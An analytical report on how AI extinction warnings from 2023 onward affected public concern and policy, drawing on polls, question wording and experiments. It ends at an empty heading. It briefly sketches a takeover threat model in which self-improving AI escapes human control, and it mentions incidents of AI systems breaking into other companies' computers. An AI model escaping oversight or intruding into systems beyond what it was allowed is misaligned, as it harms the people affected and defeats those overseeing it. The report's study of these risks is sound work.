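# Did publicising AI extinction risk raise or lower the standing of AI safety concerns after 2023?

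## The question and how an answer can be measured

Some AI researchers and company leaders believe that AI could kill all or nearly all people. Most of them are thinking of superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Their worry is roughly that a capable enough system could help design a more capable successor, which could help design another, until people no longer understood or controlled what they had built. If such a system also ran much of the machinery people depend on and had goals that conflicted with human survival, people might be unable to stop it. AI safety is work and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI, especially this loss of control. An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all people.

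The idea is decades old, but before 2023 it had little place in mainstream politics. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's National Science and Technology Council described the scenario, noted that some influential industry leaders had raised it, and concluded that it "should have little impact on current policy". The council reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and pay for research on the longer term.

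Seven years later, according to the White House transcript of a press briefing on 30 March 2023, a reporter quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. The expert had said that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". The subject still drew laughter from the room and from the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, who thanked the reporter for the drama and moved on.

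Two prominent warnings appeared that spring. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked in its pause letter for a six-month halt to training systems stronger than GPT-4. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published the CAIS statement, a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. By September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning of his own, senators were no longer laughing. The Republican Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The response had clearly changed, but it is much harder to establish how much of the change the warnings caused and whether they helped or harmed AI safety.

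### Four claims about what the warnings did

People who work on AI safety mostly think the warnings won attention and legitimacy. *Effective AI Outreach*, a forum post on how to build public support, says the pause letter put AI risk on governments' agendas, though it did not bring a pause. Legitimacy takes more than attention, since people can notice an idea and still find it ridiculous. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They learn to find the belief that AI will kill everyone shameful if the speaker sounds ashamed of it, and can take it seriously more easily if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. Famous names help in the same way. *The Overton Window Widens* reassures people nervous about voicing "a weird belief" by listing mainstream newspapers that had covered the risk and public figures who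 had spoken about it, including Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking.

A second camp, including many researchers who study AI's current effects on people, holds that the warnings drew attention away from present harms, meaning those that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue this on the grounds that attention and resources are limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in choosing what to attend to. They also argue that rules designed for superintelligence may fit other problems badly. Limits on releasing models openly make sense if the aim is to stop a system escaping human control, but they could also hinder transparency or help a monopoly. They acknowledge that talk of rogue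 superintelligence draws policymakers towards AI safety, but fear that the tactic may backfire.

The backlash claim is that the warnings themselves provoke opposition to safety concerns, or to the people who hold them. The people who worry about this are often sympathetic to AI safety. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an early version in *GPT2, Five Years On* (Clark 2024). He wrote that people who think they are fighting for the human race see no reason to compromise, do not notice how unpopular their proposals are, and so help to create their own opposition. Such opponents use the word "doomer", a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe.

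Free-market writers, technology investors and some people inside the AI companies make the remaining claim, that the warnings lead to regulation that does more harm than good. Clark argues that proposals based on more extreme risks tend to give regulators more power, and that governments rarely give power back. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* argues that scare tactics push the public and policymakers towards extreme steps and crowd out reasoned discussion. A *Washington Post* editorial in September 2026 also raised the concern that Congress would overregulate. The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, which summarises the editorial, points out that the *Post*'s owner, Jeff Bezos, co-founded an AI lab. An essay in Undark suggests that the warnings could also produce bad policy by reducing regulation, because officials who believe AI is powerful enough to end humanity may decide that they cannot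 let China get it first.

More than one of these claims can be true. Warnings might win attention in one year and provoke a backlash in the next. The backlash claim and the bad-regulation claim conflict somewhat, because a backlash strong enough to stop every bill would also stop the harmful ones, but each claim could be true of a different government.

### Five measures of standing

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. The standing of a concern is how seriously people and governments take it, and that has at least five parts.

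The simplest measure is belief, or whether people think AI could cause extinction. In a September 2026 Politico poll, covered in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 63% of Americans said that AI could destroy humanity one day. That figure counts everyone who rated the risk from "moderate" to "certain", so it includes many people who are far from convinced.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about, as distinct from whether they say they are worried when asked. The gap between the two is large for AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in the paper's own survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate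 change, mental health or unemployment. A question about priorities can also hide what people believe. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 26% of people rejected the statement. Their most common reason, given by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more, and people who gave that reason may well think the risk is real.

Support for measures means backing for a specific policy, such as a licence, a safety test or a pause. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured carrying on. Since 63% saw some risk to humanity, at least 15% saw a risk but did not favour a pause.

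Government action covers laws, orders, agencies and treaties. It excludes speeches, which are a poor guide to action. *What Washington Says About AGI* used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from late 2025, to search the public statements of every member of the US Congress. Only about 20 members seemed to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the full range of mental tasks. Seven of them were mainly or only worried about losing a race to China. A commenter who works in policy warned that a politician can profess concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

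Trust in the people who warn about AI is often left out, although it can move in the opposite direction to all the other measures. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* accuses the industry of talking about doom because it excites investors. Some also suspect that companies asking for regulation want regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they should restrain. Someone can therefore accept that AI might kill everyone and still think the people giving that warning are the least suitable to write the law.

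The measures can diverge. Suppose a famous engineer warns on television that AI could kill everyone, and a pollster questions 1,000 adults before and after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: say AI could cause extinction | 400 | 550 |
| Salience: name AI among the three biggest problems | 50 | 50 |
| Support: favour licences for frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) | 600 | 560 |
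| Government action | none | an inquiry, no law |
| Trust: have confidence in the scientists who warn | 500 | 400 |

The warning has reached people who had never considered the matter, and 150 more of them now tell the pollster they believe it. They still care more about rent and hospitals, so the issue's salience is unchanged. Support for licences falls by 40 people because they now associate the idea with the engineer, and 100 people have lost trust in the engineer, who they think is selling something. Using accurate figures, an advocate could call the broadcast a triumph because belief rose, and a critic could call it a disaster because trust fell.

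### Why cause is hard to establish

The engineer may not have caused any of the rise shown in the table. Suppose a company released a startling new chatbot in the same month. People in a neighbouring country got the chatbot but never heard the warning, and belief there rose from 400 to 520 in 1,000. The warning's contribution would then be about 150 minus 120, or 30 people in 1,000, which is three percentage points rather than the fifteen the table seems to show. This subtraction works only if, without the warning, belief would have risen by the same amount in both countries.

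The real warnings can't be tested against a neighbouring country that didn't hear them. They reached much of the world along with ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, and GPT-4, which appeared in March 2023, the month of the pause letter. The technology also helped to produce the warnings, since several people spoke out because the new systems had surprised them. Later years added fears about jobs, incidents in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers, and a revolt against data centres, the vast buildings of computers that run AI. Lichtenberg notes that, according to several trackers, American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, half a year before Coxon resigned. In Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun*, an executive at a cybersecurity company attributes the change in his customers' mood to both the posts by Anthropic staff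 and a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

It may not make sense to divide the credit between warnings and events such as hacks. A hack looks more ominous to someone who has already heard that AI could escape control, and the warning sounds more plausible after a hack. A claim can also come to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. Lichtenberg calls this an availability cascade, an idea borrowed from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so a warning's reach is little evidence of whether it is right.

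Three kinds of evidence can partly answer the question, and each has a different limitation. In an experiment, researchers show a warning to randomly chosen people and something else to the rest. Random assignment means that ChatGPT and the data centres affect both groups alike, so a difference between them must come from the message. Researchers have used this design to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. But an experiment usually measures the effect of one text on a reader within minutes. It cannot reproduce three years of headlines, or a lobbying campaign that responds to them.

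Repeated polls can track opinion over several years, but they have no control group. If pollsters ask comparable samples the same question, they can show that opinion changed and roughly when, but not why. This is enough to rule out some explanations, such as the claim that a warning "changed everything" in a month when opinion did not change. Two conflicting accounts of concern about loss of control suggest why the question must stay the same. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing a 2023 government survey and the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, describe this concern as steady at around 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, attributes to the Seismic Foundation the finding that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. These accounts can hardly both be right about the same question, and the most likely explanation is a difference in wording or in the surveys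 compared. Neither trend is strong evidence until someone compares the original questions.

A documented policy history follows a decision through drafts, speeches, testimony and votes. It can show that officials knew of a warning and acted on it, or that they had started before it came. For example, when asked about the pause letter at the March 2023 briefing, Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published the previous October, and to a review already under way. The letter therefore cannot have started that work, though it may have sped it up. Such histories are limited because politicians give the reasons that suit them, and no archive records what they would have done without the letter.

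### The Overton window

Many accounts skip these difficulties and describe the warnings as having "shifted the Overton window", the range of positions that politicians can safely hold in public. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Center, politicians mostly back policies that the public already regards as legitimate. Few leaders can move the window alone, and it usually moves because a society's norms change slowly. If this model applies to AI, warnings would influence politicians mainly through the public, and would take time.

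The Overton window describes the change from the laughter of 2023 to Cruz's remark, but does little to explain it. If the only evidence that the window moved is that senators now say new things, then saying it moved just restates that fact without identifying the cause. The cause need not be advocacy. The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window* stresses crises and outside conditions, such as COVID-19, which made forced closures and travel bans acceptable almost overnight. The Mackinac Center adds that mistakes and falsehoods can move the window just as facts can, so a shift does not show that the people pushing for it were right.

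The model was also built for policies, whereas an extinction warning is a claim about the world. A senator may now be able to call the risk frightening without hurting their career, while a vote to pause AI development remains as dangerous to that career as before.

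## The warnings of spring 2023 and opinion polls up to summer 2026

### Four warnings in ten weeks

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published the pause letter. Its signatories gave propaganda, lost jobs, human obsolescence and loss of control as reasons for the pause, and did not use the word "extinction". They also wanted measures that would outlast the six-month pause, including independent audits before training, government tracking of the most capable systems, and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessman Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

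The press widely covered the letter and the objections to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it lacked most technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything, and critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru complained that it distracted from present harms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In an article for *Time* on 29 March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. The article's line about everyone on Earth dying drew laughter in the White House press room the next day.

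In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He had not signed the pause letter and offered no programme of his own. But he was hard to dismiss as an outsider or a crank, and newspapers around the world reported his change of mind.

The CAIS statement followed on 30 May and listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. Hundreds signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Gates, more than 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman and Gates had both criticised the pause letter, but they could easily sign this statement because it proposed no measures.

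It was received more respectfully. Karine Jean-Pierre, who had laughed in March, told reporters that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Much of the coverage focused on the company leaders who had signed, and some writers suspected them of seeking publicity or favourable rules.

### The first polls

On 3 April, twelve days after the pause letter, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. People who worked on AI safety had not expected so many. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems, called the figure "surprisingly high" and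 suggested that it might affect how to talk to the public.

Critics pointed out that, just before the extinction question, the poll had asked about a pause and quoted the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran another poll on 7–11 April with 1,000 adult citizens. This time it asked about a pause afterwards, listed AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction, and did not ask people how concerned they were if they thought it impossible for AI to end humanity. The share who were concerned was again 46%. The order of the questions had evidently not produced the first result, though changing it could not remove the effect of three weeks of headlines.

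In the second poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of human extinction. About 66% of people were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, compared with 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change and 25% for an alien invasion. Only 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. The general figure should be at least as high, since it includes extinction by AI. YouGov attributed the discrepancy to the conjunction fallacy, a tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the broader possibility that includes it. Some of the concern recorded in such polls therefore seems to come from naming the threat in the question.

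Later in April the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, against 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. In their daily lives, 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and more people expected AI to do good than harm (48% to 31%). Yet many people evidently wanted caution without being frightened, as 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, with 25% against, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

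Most respondents supported a pause under several wordings of the question. YouGov's first poll, which mentioned the letter's thousand signatories and their fears, found 69% in favour. In its second poll, YouGov divided its sample among three versions: 57% supported a pause when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it repeated the original wording, and 60% when it added the critics' case. With about 330 people hearing each version, those gaps are too small to mean much. But support under the original wording had fallen eight points since the first poll, perhaps because different questions preceded it or because the initial shock had worn off.

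On 2–3 June, three days after the CAIS statement appeared, Rethink Priorities (2023) showed it to 2,407 adults. The group estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the average, so accurate news reports could give very different impressions depending on which figure they used.

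In the follow-up study by Rethink Priorities, 342 people who rejected the statement explained why. Some put other problems first, 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. One respondent remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war. The sample was small and unweighted, and people may not know their own reasons.

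Rethink Priorities had also asked about daily worry in both April and June, in the same words, so its polls can be compared before and after Hinton's departure and the CAIS statement. The answers barely changed. The share who did not worry at all went from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Daily worry about AI in general is an imprecise measure of belief in extinction, and some people may have come to believe in the risk without worrying about it daily. But these results are poor evidence that the statement alarmed the country.

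### Opinion before the warnings

YouGov first asked the question after the pause letter, so its polls cannot show whether the letter raised concern. The 46% might have been a rise from, say, 30%, or it might have been the same without the letter.

An earlier poll by Monmouth University (2023) found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that artificially intelligent machines "could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence". AI Impacts, which keeps a list of American surveys on AI, dates this telephone poll of 805 people to 30 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared and seven weeks before the pause letter. In 2015, 44% had been worried and 55% had been not too worried or not worried at all. More than half of Americans were therefore worried before any of the warnings of spring 2023. Earlier warnings, science fiction and ChatGPT itself may all have contributed.

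British polling gives a better record of change. For years YouGov (2023) had asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Robots or AI was chosen by 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in early June 2023, days after the CAIS statement. No other cause had gained. Support for government contingency plans against robots and AI had risen by 20 points in a year, to 64%. The share who expected human extinction in their lifetime barely moved, so Britons had not become more pessimistic about extinction in general.

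This is good evidence that AI rose as a perceived threat. But ChatGPT, GPT-4 and all four warnings came out between the last two British polls, so the polls can't separate their effects. An American trend has the same problem. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Pew's question does not mention extinction, and people who had just tried a chatbot had reasons besides the warnings to feel uneasy.

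### The fall and the recovery

From 2023 on, YouGov repeated its extinction question every few months. The table gives the total who were very or somewhat concerned and, where available, answers to two other questions from the same surveys.

| Date of poll | People asked | Concerned AI will end the human race | Expect negative effects on society | Want more regulation of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
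| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | – | – |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | – | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | – | – |
| March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | 42% | 67% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | 34% | 68% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% | 40% | – |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 47% | – |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 46% | 75% |

Some of this movement could be due to chance in who answered. A poll's margin of error is the range within which about 95 of 100 such samples would fall if they differed from the whole population only by chance. For the difference between two independent polls, the margin is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. YouGov gives a margin of about 4 points for the poll at the end of 2024. The first sample was huge, so its margin is about 0.7 points, or perhaps 1 after weighting. The margin on the fall is therefore √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1 points.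 Concern fell by 10 points, so the decline was real and probably between 6 and 14 points. If the comparison starts instead from the repeat poll of 1,000 people, which has a margin of 3 points, the fall is 10 points plus or minus 5, which is still a clear decline.

The fall was also gradual. YouGov (2023) recorded a drop to 43% in November, which is about the size of the poll's margin of error, and YouGov (2024) found a further drop to 39% in March, which is within that margin. These data are not enough to tie the decline to a particular event. Concern may only have been returning to its normal level, if the letter had raised it just before the series began.

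The recovery is harder to be sure of. YouGov (2025) put concern at 43% in June 2025, 7 points above the low. Each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points, which gives a margin of 5.7 for the difference between them, so the true rise could be anything from about 1 point to nearly 13. Starting from the lowest poll in a series also tends to make later rises look larger. But the March 2025 figure was almost as low, and the latest poll, YouGov (2026), put concern at 45%. That is 9 points above the low, with a combined margin of 5.5, so a real recovery is very likely. The net change over the three years since the first wave is a fall of 1 point, give or take 4.

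These margins cover only chance. YouGov draws its samples from people who have volunteered to take surveys, and volunteers may differ from everyone else. If they differ in the same way each time, the error mostly cancels out when waves are compared. Changes in the rest of the questionnaire are a bigger problem for those comparisons. In 2026, YouGov asked people to rate other AI dangers, such as deepfakes and surveillance, before asking about extinction, which might have made them more pessimistic. But YouGov also asked about such dangers in March 2025, when concern was only 37%, so the list alone doesn't explain the recovery.

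A broader souring on AI better explains the rise in concern about extinction. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society fell during 2024, then rose by 13 points between December 2024 and June 2025. Over the spring of 2025, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and several other worries rose by about as much. Concern about extinction rose along with these other worries, which would be unexpected if a message specifically about extinction had caused most of the increase. The warnings may still have affected opinion of AI as a whole.

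Support for regulation held steady in 2024 while concern about extinction drifted to its lowest point. Support was 67% in March and 68% in December, and had reached 75% by 2026. A polling memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) cites another YouGov survey from September 2024, in which 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 15 points more than in a similar poll a year earlier. People who wanted AI companies regulated seem to have had other reasons that persisted as fear of extinction declined.

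The other American trends are much the same, with unease jumping in 2023 and rising again later over more practical concerns. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed after 2023, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 39% to 55% in two years, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected more harm than good from AI in March 2026, up from 44% in April 2025, and 70% thought it would reduce job opportunities.

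Pew and YouGov found opposite age patterns in 2023. On Pew's question about AI in daily life, concern was highest among over-65s (61%) and lowest among under-30s (42%). On YouGov's question about the end of the human race, 60% of under-30s were concerned, compared with 30% of over-65s. General unease about AI is therefore a poor measure of belief in extinction, and either can rise without the other.

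### Belief without priority

By the summer of 2026, a large minority of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but few treated AI as a leading political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

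A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two priorities, which leaves only about 2% who both thought it likely and ranked AI. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these fractions rough, but expecting extinction appears to have made voters barely more likely to name AI as a priority.

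This could have several explanations. Some respondents may have given pollsters an answer they had never considered and would not act on. Others may expect extinction in the distant future, or think that politicians can do nothing about it. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move very fast. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. Yank-Jacobs feared that AI would become a priority only after a crisis.

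YouGov's 2026 survey supports the point about everyday life. Sixty-three per cent of people were very concerned about deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about the replacement of jobs. The lowest of the fifteen dangers listed, the reinforcement of social biases, had 37%, while only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. But 57% were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions, an item closer to AI safety. Loss of control seems to worry people more when a question describes it as something that could affect a loan application or a court case than when it is linked to the end of the world, though the survey did not ask respondents to compare the two.

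### How wording changes the answer

Pollsters have reported figures from 4% to 78% for what newspapers present as the same belief, a spread too wide for differences in opinion to explain. YouGov got three very different results from Americans between June and October 2025. In June, 43% were concerned that AI would end the human race. In August, 16% put AI among their three choices from a list of extinction causes that YouGov had long used in Britain (YouGov, 2025). In October, 53% of the 1,770 adults surveyed gave the pessimistic answer to a question about whether AI would destroy humanity someday (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025).

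The highest figures come from questions about what AI "could" do. A YouGov poll of August 2023, reported by the Miami radio station WIOD in *Poll* (2023), found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In December 2025 YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could threaten humanity.

| What people had to say | Who and when | Share |
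|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | US voters, August 2023 (WIOD) | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| They are concerned AI could pose a threat to humanity | Britons, December 2025 (YouGov) | 75% |
| They are worried AI could one day put human existence at risk | US adults, January 2023 (Monmouth University) | 55% |
| They are concerned AI will end the human race | US adults, spring 2026 (YouGov) | 45% |
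| AI is at least somewhat likely to end humanity, with no deadline | US adults, April 2023 (YouGov) | 44% |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | US voters, summer 2026 (Jain) | 27% |
| Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | US adults, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | 22% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | US adults, August 2025 (YouGov) | 16% |
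| Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | US adults, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | 9% |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | US adults, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | 4% |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should agree that AI "could one day" threaten humanity. Fewer people agree when a poll question says "likely", because some think the threat is merely possible. A deadline lowers agreement further, because many who expect a catastrophe expect it long after their own deaths. When a question asks people to rank threats but allows only one answer, someone who thinks AI and nuclear war are both serious dangers has to leave one out.

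"Concerned" is the most ambiguous of these words. Rethink Priorities pointed out that a respondent might take it to mean how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mix of these. A person who thinks the chance is tiny may still say they are somewhat concerned because extinction would be so bad. Without contradicting themselves, they might tell another pollster that extinction is unlikely and that they never think about AI day to day. In early 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race and found 41% concerned. A month later, 45% said they were concerned about AI doing so, although the broader category includes AI. The gap is within the margin of error, but it runs in the same direction as the conjunction fallacy of 2023.

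Headlines usually omit these distinctions. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* cited the October 2025 poll to say that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day". The poll's figure was 53%, a narrow majority given its margin of error of 3.1 points. Seven months later, The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, and the share who said yes was about half as high.

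## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of the 2023 warnings worried less that the warnings would change people's beliefs than that they would draw attention away from other problems. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had already reported experts' fears that stories about superintelligence might distract from more pressing problems. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the same complaint in mid-May, soon after Hinton left Google. They treated his warning as science fiction and said that AI's present risks were real and that experts had been pointing them out for years.

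After the CAIS statement, the standard objection became that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In June Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, called such talk a "ghost story" and said it was drawing attention away from the problem regulators needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said it distracted from tractable problems that people could start on immediately. In October Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that prioritising hypothetical harms over existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention.

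The journal *Nature* sided with the critics in a June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors had two main objections to the doomsday story. The first was that it encouraged countries to race each other, which brought tech companies investment and weakened the case for regulating them. The second was that it let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both could be true even if nobody paid any less attention to bias or fraud, so evidence about attention can settle only part of *Nature*'s argument.

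### How one worry might crowd out another

Most of these critics said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms but did not explain how. Richards and colleagues did, in a July 2023 essay in *Noema*. They argue that institutions have limited attention, so a new priority must displace something else. They compare extinction by AI with an asteroid strike, which governments spend little on preventing because it is improbable and the money has better uses. They say that making the prevention of AI extinction a global priority would necessarily take attention and resources from AI's effects on workers, privacy, cybersecurity and biased decisions.

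Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritising extinction may impair work on known harms, but that prioritising known harms does not impair work on extinction. Finite attention can't explain this asymmetry by itself, since time spent on bias is also time not spent on superintelligence. The asymmetry has to come from the severity of the threat. If people multiply how bad an outcome is by how likely it is, a danger that would kill everyone can outrank all the others even when its probability is very low. Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

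One reply is that attention is finite, but AI's share of it is not fixed. Suppose a legislative committee spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. If a warning persuades members to spend four of those days on extinction, present harms lose four days. But if the warning convinces them that AI deserves twenty days, eight of which go to extinction, present harms gain two days, and the extra ten come from subjects such as farming or shipping. Even then, a critic could point out that the share of AI time spent on present harms had fallen from 100% to 60%. For most of 2023, hardly anyone on either side checked which case was closer to reality.

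### The Zurich experiments

The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May 2024) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June 2024) had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

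Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in sensationalism.

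In Study 1, participants rated how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure "capability". They later realised that it might mix up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of an outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). Study 3 used all three measures. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating.

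| What people rated | Study and scale | Change | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
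| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Testing many hypotheses at that threshold makes false positives likely. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and if the headlines had no effect on anything, about three of those tests would still come out significant by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). The adjusted P values allow for this.

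After adjustment, the headlines still clearly raised belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, at least on the five-point scale. The rise of 0.28 points is modest, equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up by one point. The adjustment removes most of the evidence that the same headlines made people more worried about present harms, leaving only a rise of 0.18 in Study 1. The experiments therefore give weak support to the idea that worrying about one AI risk makes people worry more about others.

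The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result in the table that favours the distraction argument. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but that is a poor reason to ignore it. A better reason is that Study 3 found a small rise on the same measure. Study 3's P value implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, but not with a fall as large as Study 2's. However, the studies differed in ways that might matter. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas participants in Study 3 rated them all.

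In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely, whichever headlines they had seen. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. That is odd if they were comparing everyone's death with biased software, and it makes the impact scale hard to trust as a measure of how bad people think an outcome would be.

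### What a rating cannot measure

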